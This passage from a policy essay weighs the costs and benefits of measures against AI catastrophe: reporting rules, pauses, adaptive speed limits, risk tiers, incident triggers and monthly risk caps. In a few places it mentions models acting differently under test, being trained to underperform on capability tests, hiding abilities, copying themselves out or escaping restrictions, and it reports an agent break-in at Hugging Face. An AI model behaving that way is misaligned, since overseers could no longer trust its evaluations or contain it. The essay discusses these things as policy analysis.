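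This argument, like Bernardi and colleagues' case for adaptation, is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) makes an exception for a sudden break in progress, such as AI that improves itself. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan called a closed loop of self-improvement with too little human oversight a better target for regulation than computing power or levels of harm.

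### Does refusing to estimate avoid the problem?

A government that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide what to do. Suppose it rejects a $100 million reporting rule because the costs seem too high. If it counts only American lives, it is acting as if the rule would reduce the annual risk of extinction by less than 1 in 34 million. Someone who thinks the rule would reduce the risk by more than that has a reason to object, even if the government never considered that number.

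Lawmakers could reply that they rejected the rule to protect people's freedom, whatever the probability. They could include that concern in the comparison by requiring a restriction's expected benefits to be, say, ten times its cost. This would raise p* tenfold, whereas the disproportion factor in British safety law lowers it. If they won't trade any freedom for less risk, the formula can't guide their decision, but they also can't give uncertainty about p as their reason for rejecting the rule.

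Narayanan and Kapoor make rough estimates of their own. They claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, so they estimate that e is negative. They also consider a 15% risk about a thousand times too high for anyone to call themselves an optimist, which puts the limit for optimism at roughly 0.015%. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their newsletter (then called AI Snake Oil), objected in a comment that uncertainty also means the risk could be high. If policies should be helpful when the risk is negligible, he asked, shouldn't they also be helpful when it is high?

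Another reader objected that p has no clear baseline, because companies would do some safety work anyway to make products that customers want. A government judging a new measure can account for that expected work in the starting risk, as in Ord's estimate.

### Which verdicts survive a tenfold error?

Even very rough ranges can settle some choices. The table compares a reporting rule with a one-year pause, and gives each of the three inputs a low value and a high value ten times as large. The probability of catastrophe is 1% or 10% over a century for the pause, and 0.01% or 0.1% a year for the reporting rule. The rule removes 0.01% or 0.1% of the risk and costs $100 million or $1 billion a year. The pause removes 3% or 30% of the risk, and without it AI would have prevented 10% or all of that year's deaths. The comparison counts every life equally and leaves out economic growth.

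| Probability | Effectiveness | Cost | Reporting rule: benefit ÷ cost | Pause: benefit ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | 800 | 48 |
| High | High | High | 80 | 4.8 |
| High | Low | Low | 80 | 4.8 |
| Low | High | Low | 80 | 4.3 |
| High | Low | High | 8 | 0.48 |
| Low | High | High | 8 | 0.43 |
| Low | Low | Low | 8 | 0.43 |
| Low | Low | High | 0.8 | 0.04 |

The reporting rule is worth its cost in seven of the eight cases and narrowly fails in the other, while the pause is worth its cost in only four. Two people could therefore disagree about every input and still both support the reporting rule, but they would need to settle some of their disagreements before agreeing on the pause.

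The forecasts from the 2022 tournament don't settle the choice about the pause either. At the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, the pause is justified only if its effectiveness is high and its cost is low. At 12%, the upper end of the AI experts' middle range, it is justified unless its effectiveness is low and its cost is high. Better evidence about the pause's effectiveness or AI's medical benefits could matter as much as a better estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

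The reporting rule's advantage partly depends on the moral choice to count lives outside the United States. If only American lives count, its ratios are about 24 times lower, and it too passes in just four cases. The table also includes only cases in which both measures reduce the risk, because multiplying or dividing e by ten never makes it negative. It therefore can't be used to answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that a restriction might do more harm than good.

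### Choosing measures that do well across the range

A government can sometimes choose between measures without deciding which probability is right. For example, it can work out how much worse each measure would do than the best option at each possible level of risk. This shortfall is called regret, and the government picks the measure whose largest regret is smallest.

In the earlier example, a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000, the cheap measure costs 1 and removes 20% of the risk, and the expensive one costs 50 and removes 40%. Suppose the probability of catastrophe could be anywhere from 0.3% to 30%. Doing nothing could then be as much as 70 units worse than the best choice, and the expensive measure could be as much as 48.8 units worse. The cheap measure is the safest choice because it is never more than 11 units worse.

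This rule gives no weight to any particular probability, but its result depends heavily on the range of probabilities considered. If the top of the range were 90% instead of 30%, the cheap measure could be 131 units worse than the best choice, and the government should pick the expensive one. The choice changes once the top of the range passes about 49%, so someone still has to decide whether such high estimates are credible enough to include.

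Under Narayanan and Kapoor's simpler test, a policy should still help, or at least do no harm, if its main assumptions are wrong. Most of their proposals for resilience pass. But they also support the open release of AI models to promote competition and help defenders, while accepting that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. That proposal fails their test, though they ask governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

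Experts can also describe their uncertainty without reducing it to one number. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends that risk analysts supplement probabilities with other tools because there is so little evidence about AI catastrophes.

### Paying for information first

When a decision depends on which part of the range is right, it can be worth investigating before deciding. Suppose p is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, and a one-year pause would remove 30% of the risk but forgo all the lives that AI would have saved that year. The pause has a p* of 2.3%, so it is justified only if p is 10%. On average, pausing immediately is worth about as much as cutting extinction risk by 1 percentage point. If the government could learn the true value of p first, and pause only if it was 10%, the average would rise to about 1.2 points.

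The extra 0.2 points are worth roughly $160 trillion at $10 million per life. A research programme with a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the question would therefore be worth about $16 billion. This assumes the answer arrives while a pause is still possible and the government would act on it.

Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that average probabilities are misleading when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. If a government has to choose now, with no chance to learn more, the average is still the right value of p, provided that the measure's cost and effectiveness don't vary with p. In this example the average is 5.5%, which favours the pause. But the average doesn't show the even chance that the pause is a mistake, and so doesn't show the value of finding out whether it is.

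Evidence about p may be hard to get. Few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, even though they had months to persuade one another and were paid to do it. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but would describe current systems rather than the future ones people worry about.

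Research on narrower questions is more promising. Narayanan and Kapoor want studies of how criminals and terrorists actually use AI, and they think forecasters can usefully predict AI's abilities and economic effects. Researchers could also test whether a safeguard stops attacks or a reporting system catches incidents. These results wouldn't establish p, but they could narrow the range for e, which matters just as much in the table.

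### Slow adoption

A government can also let AI spread gradually and adjust the pace as evidence arrives. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how quickly different industries should adopt a technology that raises productivity but might prove harmful. They find that adoption should be gradual, usually starting slowly and then speeding up.

The result depends on society learning about the danger over time and on some of the harm being hard to reverse. If an industry that has adopted the technology can't easily switch back, waiting preserves the option of avoiding the harm. As time passes without a disaster, people can become more confident that the technology is safe, so more industries can adopt it.

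Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster progress can justify slower adoption if the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity. Suppose an industry gains 10 units by adopting AI a year early, but there is a 10% chance that the AI turns out to be harmful and the industry can't stop using it. If the harm is 80 units, the expected loss is 8, so the industry should adopt early. If faster progress makes the technology twice as powerful by the time the harm appears, the harm doubles to 160 units and the expected loss to 16, so the industry should wait.

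In the model, companies adopt the technology too quickly if they don't bear all the harm. A uniform rule helps but usually isn't enough, because the best pace differs between industries. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the best policy might combine a tax on machine learning with limits on its use in particular sectors.

The case for slow adoption weakens if people learn about a technology mainly by using it, because slower use then means slower learning. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) classifies Joshua Gans's model of AI adoption as one where people learn this way. Gans (2024) adds that regulating AI might not prevent the harms even if they turn out to be real. Acemoglu and Lensman's result also applies more to the use of AI across the economy than to the development of frontier models, because keeping AI out of hospitals and banks would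 do little to prevent a catastrophe caused by a single system in a laboratory.

### Adaptive speed limits

Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and can't undo earlier increases. The technology is either good or bad. The company and the regulator start with the same belief about which is more likely, but the company may learn more than the regulator does. The company also cares less than society about the harm, or gains more from success.

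The regulator works out how quickly it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. It then sets that path as an upper limit for the company, and adjusts how quickly the limit rises as new evidence arrives.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better result in the worst case, whatever the company knows privately and however strongly it prefers risk. If the company scales up as fast as the limit allows, society gets the path the regulator would have chosen. If the company goes slower, it must have found a reason for caution, and that reason also justifies caution for society, which is less willing to take risks.

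They also show that, of the policies with that guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would never want to replace later, provided the technology can take only a finite number of levels. A company therefore gains nothing by rushing ahead or holding back in the hope of a different rule. The results still hold if safety research can turn a bad technology into a good one over time.

The speed limit protects society even if the regulator knows little about the company, but the regulator can still set it wrongly by misjudging the danger. Setting the limit requires a starting value for p and estimates of the benefits and harms. A regulator that started with the superforecasters' 0.38% could allow much faster scaling than one that started with 12%, and the theorem doesn't show which value is right. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce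 them.

The guarantee also requires a limit that the company can't evade, and the model includes no rival company or country that could go faster. The assumption about preferences matters too, because a speed limit would not speed up a company that feared lawsuits so much that it was more cautious than society. Learning by doing is useful only if there is still time to stop after the first sign of danger.

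In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was, in hindsight, premature, because people had since learned a great deal from more powerful systems that had not caused significant harm. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Under an adaptive limit, a regulator that learned of the attack could have slowed further scaling without deciding whether AI should stop altogether.

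## Can responses be tied in advance to levels of estimated risk?

A government could decide in advance what it would do at each level of risk. It would then have less to argue about in an emergency, and companies could plan for the response. Astronomers already publish such a scale for asteroids, and several researchers have proposed versions for AI.

### How the Torino scale works

The Torino scale gives a level from 0 to 10 to any asteroid or comet that might hit Earth in the next hundred years. Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at MIT, presented an early version in 1995, and a conference in Turin adopted a revised one in 1999. In an interview reported by Rayl (2005), Binzel said the scale lets scientists "convey concisely how much real danger, or lack thereof" a new object poses.

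Astronomers first calculate the probability of an impact. Their observations give a region of space where the object might be when it passes Earth, and the probability depends on how much of that region Earth covers. They then estimate the energy of the impact in megatons from the object's size, density and speed. The probability and energy together determine the level. Objects with less than one megaton of energy are always rated 0. One such object exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured about 1,500 people.

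| Energy of impact | Level as the probability rises |
|---|---|
| 10 megatons | 1 from 0.05%, 3 from 1%, 8 from 99% |
| 1,000 megatons | 1 from 0.002%, 2 from 0.2%, 4 from 1%, 5 from 22%, 9 from 99% |
| 1 million megatons | 1 from 0.00002%, 2 from 0.002%, 6 from 0.2%, 7 from 1%, 10 from 99% |

On the Torino scale, a thousandfold increase in energy lowers the probability needed for level 1 a hundredfold. This is close to weighting by expected loss, because an explosion with a thousand times the energy devastates only about a hundred times the area. Level 10 is for a collision that is certain to happen and could threaten civilisation. Such collisions happen at most about once in 100,000 years, according to NASA's *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*.

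The Planetary Society's *How astronomers rank dangerous asteroids (and what that means for you)* describes the scale as a guide to how experts, governments and the public should respond. But a level doesn't oblige anyone to act, and space agencies use separate rules to decide when to act. The International Asteroid Warning Network issues a warning when an object more than 10 metres across has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. Agencies start planning how to deflect it if it is also more than 50 metres across and could hit within 50 years. Preparations on the ground, such as evacuation plans, start when an object more than 20 metres across has at least a 10% chance of hitting within 20 years.

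### The asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It is about 60 metres across, roughly the size of the object that exploded over Tunguska in Siberia in 1908. Three days later, astronomers estimated a 0.1% chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032, which made it level 1. The estimate passed 1% on 27 January, and the asteroid moved from level 1 to level 3, because level 2 is only for larger objects. The warning network issued its notice two days later.

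The probability peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. More observations then brought it down quickly, and by 23 February the asteroid was back at level 0. Astronomers now expect it to miss Earth by more than 250,000 kilometres.

The probability rose at first because the observations were improving. In early January, astronomers could predict the asteroid's distance from Earth on the day in question only to within about 10 million kilometres. By 18 February they could predict it to within half a million. Earth was still inside the shrinking region of possible positions, so it took up a larger share of that region. A few days later the region no longer included Earth.

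If the estimates are accurate, about 99 in 100 asteroid warnings issued at a probability of 1% will be false alarms. Space agencies can accept that because they respond at 1% with telescope time and planning, which cost little. Nobody launched a spacecraft or evacuated a city when one asteroid's estimated chance of hitting Earth reached 3.1%.

Even warnings that take little effort to issue can cause unnecessary alarm. Exaggerated press coverage of level 1 asteroids led astronomers to reword the threat scale in 2005, changing the label for that level from "events meriting careful monitoring" to "normal". In *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised*, the researcher Benny Peiser objected that the scale still tended to flag objects before astronomers had enough data to know where the objects were going.

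### What AI lacks

Astronomers who use the same physics and similar observations get similar answers. On the day NASA put the chance of an asteroid impact at 3.1%, the European Space Agency put it at 2.8%. By contrast, the estimates from the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise on AI differed by a factor of about 170.

Astronomers also knew the exact day of the possible impact almost eight years ahead, and they learned more about the same asteroid with each new observation. Nobody knows when an AI catastrophe might happen. AI researchers gather evidence constantly, but by the time they understand one system, companies have built a stronger one. The evidence about AI can also be distorted in ways that asteroid observations can't, because a company can change what it reports to get a lower risk rating, and a model might behave differently during a test.

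The closest precedent for an AI scale may therefore be the colour-coded terror alert that the US government introduced in 2002. It had five levels, from green for low risk to red for severe risk, but officials had no formula for choosing between them and published no criteria. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour, so it gave people little reason to change what they were doing. Tom Ridge, the first homeland security secretary, didn't raise the level just before the 2004 presidential election, but he later wrote that cabinet colleagues had urged him to and that he had wondered whether their reasons were political.

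The US government dropped its colour-coded terrorism alerts in 2011. The alerts that replaced them describe a particular threat, advise people what to do and expire on a set date unless officials extend them. A scale for AI could get stuck at a middle level, as the colour scale did, because an official who lowered it would take the blame for any disaster that followed.

### Scales and tiers for AI

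After signing the 2023 open letter that called for a pause, the physicist Tommaso Dorigo proposed a Torino scale for AI on the website Science 2.0. He sorted threats into five bands of likelihood and three of severity. A threat to humanity's existence gets a 10 if its probability is above 0.01% and a 9 if it is lower. The scale can't help a government decide whether to pause, because it gives risks of 0.02% and 60% the same level, and a one-year pause in the main example becomes worthwhile at 6.5%. Dorigo calls the likelihoods arbitrary and warns against using the values to allocate resources.

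Another proposal, Turchin and Denkenberger's *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale, similar to Torino scale*, mostly avoids probabilities. It uses six colours, from white to purple. The colour depends on the probability of a disaster over the next hundred years if experts know it, and otherwise, as with AI, on how much prevention the risk requires. Turchin and Denkenberger rate AI red, nuclear war and synthetic biology orange, natural pandemics yellow and asteroids green.

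This method can communicate a judgment that experts have already made, but it can't support that judgment. AI is rated red because experts judge that it needs strong prevention, so the rating can't also be the reason it needs strong prevention. Turchin and Denkenberger reply that the prevention required often depends little on the probability. That is true of measures that impose little burden, such as reporting rules, but the case for a pause or a ban depends heavily on the probability.

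*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to tying a response to each level of risk. Its tiers would depend on both the probability and the severity of harm. In one example, a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable but a 5% chance is not. Developers would assess a model before training, at several points during it, and again after release, because new tools or new criminals can make an old model more dangerous. Developers would have to use safeguards that bring the model down to an acceptable tier, or keep it off the market.

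Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to choose those safeguards. A regulator could set a limit on risk and let each company find the cheapest way to meet it, or it could require particular safeguards at each tier, whatever they cost. A limit on risk encourages companies to invent cheaper safeguards, but it only works if someone can measure how much risk each safeguard removes. When nobody can measure this, which is often true for loss of control, they would base the tiers on detailed scenarios or, failing that, on what a model can do.

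They want the tiers to include a margin for error that grows with the danger. They also think regulators should weigh a model's benefits, but only once researchers can compare them with its risks. Until then, a company could know which tier its model was in without knowing whether the required response was worth its cost. This matters much more for a halt in development than for a content filter.

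### Using incidents as triggers

A government could also tie its responses to events instead of risk estimates. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applies them to ten cases. Five cases qualified for a full response and two for an alert. The other three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, qualified for neither.

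Under these criteria, some events require an immediate response even if nobody has been hurt. They include an AI system helping someone make a biological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of a model. Gomez and colleagues borrowed the idea from the World Health Organization, whose members must report even a single case of smallpox. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified as a loss of control.

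Gomez and colleagues also found that assessing incidents one at a time misses harm that builds up. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who hadn't consented, but no single image would trigger an international response. They recommend grouping incidents with a common cause, and responding to continuing harms when their rate changes abnormally. A regulator could use the same method to watch for a rise in attempts by AI agents to escape their restrictions, even if every attempt failed.

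An incident still has to change the estimated risk enough to justify the response. If a government puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%, and a pause is justified at 6.5%, an incident should trigger the pause only if it is at least about seven times as likely to happen in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. An AI system hiding its abilities and copying itself to outside computers might meet that standard, but an incident caused by a badly configured test might not, because it could easily happen in a safe world too.

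*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty in which countries agree in advance to pause AI if government AI safety institutes find its risks unacceptable (Existential Risk Observatory, *New AI safety treaty paper out*). This could save months of negotiation when time is short. But the institutes would need to agree on what "unacceptable" means, and each might come under pressure from its own government.

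### Did OpenAI's trigger bind OpenAI?

AI companies mostly tie their promises to what a model can do. Capabilities are easier to test than the probability of a catastrophe, which also depends on who uses the model and how well the safeguards work. But tests can miss abilities, so a result is only a lower bound on what a model can do. Company frameworks also often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

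OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, Critical roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI couldn't rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September. Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected customers. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities.

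The trigger probably made a difference, since OpenAI stopped some work, tightened its controls and withheld the most dangerous abilities from most users. But it did not lead to a long delay, and OpenAI itself decided both when Astra had reached Critical and when the safeguards were good enough. The Hugging Face attack had also given the company strong reasons to act, regardless of its framework. This is decent evidence that a company will take precautions it has promised in advance, but poor evidence that it would accept a year's pause, especially as Anthropic had already weakened its own pledge to pause.

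### A monthly limit on risk

The AI Futures Project proposes that governments limit the risk itself. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how much existential risk each company will pose over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and enforce a limit, for example 1% per company per month. With three companies at the limit, the total risk would be about 3% a month, and the cumulative risk would reach 40% after about 17 months.

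The group accepts that this limit is enormously high. By comparison, the US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a 1 in a billion chance of catastrophic failure for each hour an aircraft flies. But even keeping risk to 1% a month may be hard when AI is improving very quickly. Risk at that level is also high enough to justify responses with large downsides. If AI would prevent all deaths, a one-month halt does about as much harm as a 0.06 percentage point increase in extinction risk. For a company at the limit, the halt is therefore worthwhile if it permanently removes at least 6% of that month's risk.

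Unlike a fixed pause, a limit on risk rewards companies for making their AI safer, because they can then develop it faster. A company might, for example, choose a less efficient design that is easier to monitor. However, companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project also worries that a badly run system could displace simpler rules that are harder to cheat.

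In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks when a regulator can promise both a monthly limit on risk and a deadline, so that no stage of AI development arrives more than 12 months late. The limit is about 1.6% per company, or 4.9% for three companies together. Without any safety research, the final system in Gan's takeoff model would be nearly 60 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. This would take 17.2 months if developers used all their computing power for safety.

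Development takes 18 months at full speed, so a 12-month delay brings the total to 30 months. Under any rule, keeping both promises requires productivity of at least 57% (17.2 ÷ 30) of what the model assumes. The real minimum is higher, because this calculation leaves no computing power for developing AI.

Gan also describes a plan that keeps both promises if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Developers spend the first 12 months on safety research alone. They then follow the original path of development a year late, using an eighth of their computing power for it and the rest for safety. At 69%, the plan leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe, compared with 75% for development at full speed in the main scenario. Between 57% and 69%, nobody knows whether any plan would work.

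In exchange for this safety, customers would go without the developers' AI services until month 30. They would lose all the value of those services in the first two years, and 13% of the value over five years. If research proved as productive as assumed, developers could spend only 7.5 months on safety at the start. The five-year loss would then fall to 4.1%, with a probability of catastrophe of about 8%.

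Reducing the risk from 75% to 8% removes 89% of it. If a one-year delay were as effective, and AI would prevent all deaths, a risk of 0.8% would justify the delay, before counting the lost services. But the plan depends on lessons from early systems still applying to later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless, research would have to be more productive than Gan assumes for the plan to work.

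A monthly limit alone doesn't guarantee a low total risk. If developers ran exactly at Gan's limit for all 30 months, the total probability of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. The plan's total is much lower because the risk stays far below the limit for most of that time. A regulator concerned about the total could instead set a limit for the whole period and subtract each month's risk from what remains.

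### A sample ladder

The required probabilities for the four responses can be compared on one scale if they all cover the same period and count the same people. The table uses the ten-year risk of extinction and counts everyone's life equally. It assumes that AI would prevent all deaths and that most of the danger a pause could reduce falls within those ten years.

| Risk over ten years | Response to add | Basis for the figure |
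|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Double safety research and require compute reporting | p* is about 0.009% for research under the middle assumption, and 0.001% for reporting |
| 0.2% | Licensing | p* is 0.18% for moving from audits to an expensive licence with a captured agency |
| 1.5% | One-year pause with rivals | p* is 1.4% if the pause removes half the risk |
| 10% | One-year pause without waiting for rivals to agree | p* is 10% if rivals have a 30% chance of complying and losing the lead is very costly |
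| 33–97% | Permanent ban | p* is 33% if AI would add 20 years to the average life, and 97% if it would add 1,360 |

The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise put the risk at about 0.016% a decade, so they should support research and reporting but nothing more. Ord's estimate of about 1% a decade is high enough to justify licensing but not a pause. The more worried group in the institute's exercise put the risk at 20% by 2100, or about 2.6% a decade, which would justify pausing jointly but not pausing first.

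The order of the responses can change depending on whose lives count. If only American lives count, the expensive licence is justified only at a risk of 4.3% a decade, while the pause needs about the same risk as when everyone counts, because its costs and benefits both fall on the people being counted. A government that took this view should try a joint pause before setting up such an expensive licensing system. A well-run licence would need a much lower risk, about 0.001% if everyone counts.

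### Gaming and false alarms

Somebody has to produce the estimate that decides which rung applies, and small choices in how they do it can change the response. Suppose nine assessors put the risk over ten years at 0.1% and a tenth puts it at 20%. The average is 2.1%, which is high enough for a joint pause, but the median is 0.1%, which is too low even for licensing. If the government used the average, one assessor who was bribed or badly mistaken could set off a pause, but if it used the median, it would ignore the tenth assessor even if that person had seen evidence the others hadn't.

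Companies could also train models to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could often catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks and seeing whether hidden abilities appear. A margin for error would also help. If tests might understate the risk threefold, a government could require licences at an estimated risk of 0.07% instead of 0.2%, though it would then require unnecessary licences more often.

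False alarms are much more costly for AI than for asteroids, at least when they trigger the stronger responses. Suppose the true risk is too low to justify a pause, but each annual estimate has a 10% chance of wrongly being high enough to trigger one. Over five years, the chance of at least one unnecessary pause is 41%. If the government acted only after two high estimates in a row, and the errors were independent, the chance would fall to about 4%. But assessors who made a mistake one year might well repeat it the next, and waiting for a second estimate would also delay a justified pause by a year.

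### Warnings that come too late

Waiting a year could be disastrous if AI improved as quickly as it does in Gan's model. At full speed, the risk exceeds the monthly limit only from month 13.1, about five months before the takeoff period ends. If auditors visited every six months, as the House draft on AI audits proposed, they would find the risk still below the limit at month 12, and the takeoff period would be over by their next visit.

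More frequent reviews would help, but they would still measure only the danger already present. The ladder would work better if assessors estimated the risk over the next year, just as astronomers estimate the chance of a collision years ahead. These forecasts would be less accurate than measurements of current systems, so a government would have to accept more false alarms to get earlier warnings.

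A government can reduce the cost of those false alarms by preparing for each rung before the risk estimate reaches it. At an estimated risk of 0.5%, for example, it could negotiate inspections with rivals, write the rules for a pause and identify the data centres those rules would cover. None of this would delay a product, and it could save months if the estimate later rose to 1.5%. Asteroid agencies similarly plan deflection missions long before they would launch one.

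### Who can move the rungs?

As the estimated risk approaches a threshold that would trigger an expensive response, the people who would lose from it have more reason to ask for a higher threshold. Behrens and Özcan found that in the nuclear, aviation, food and drug industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, and developers have to show that they meet it. Most of the 166 experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) thought that neither AI companies nor governments should set AI thresholds on their own.

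Never changing a threshold would also be a mistake, because the facts that determine it can change. If a rival that had promised to join a pause withdrew, the threshold for pausing could rightly rise from 1.5% to 10%. If researchers found that a pause would remove much more of the risk than they had thought, the threshold should fall. A government could publish the cost, effectiveness and chance of compliance used to set each threshold, and require anyone who wants to change a threshold to show which of those figures has changed. Under that rule, a rise in the estimated risk would not be a reason to raise the threshold.

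Even with such a rule, a legislature might not want an estimate to start a pause automatically, because the estimates are so unreliable. It could let the less burdensome responses begin automatically and require a vote on licensing or a pause within, say, 30 days of the estimate reaching the level set for that response. If the largest training runs were halted until the vote, opponents could not defeat the response simply by delaying the vote.
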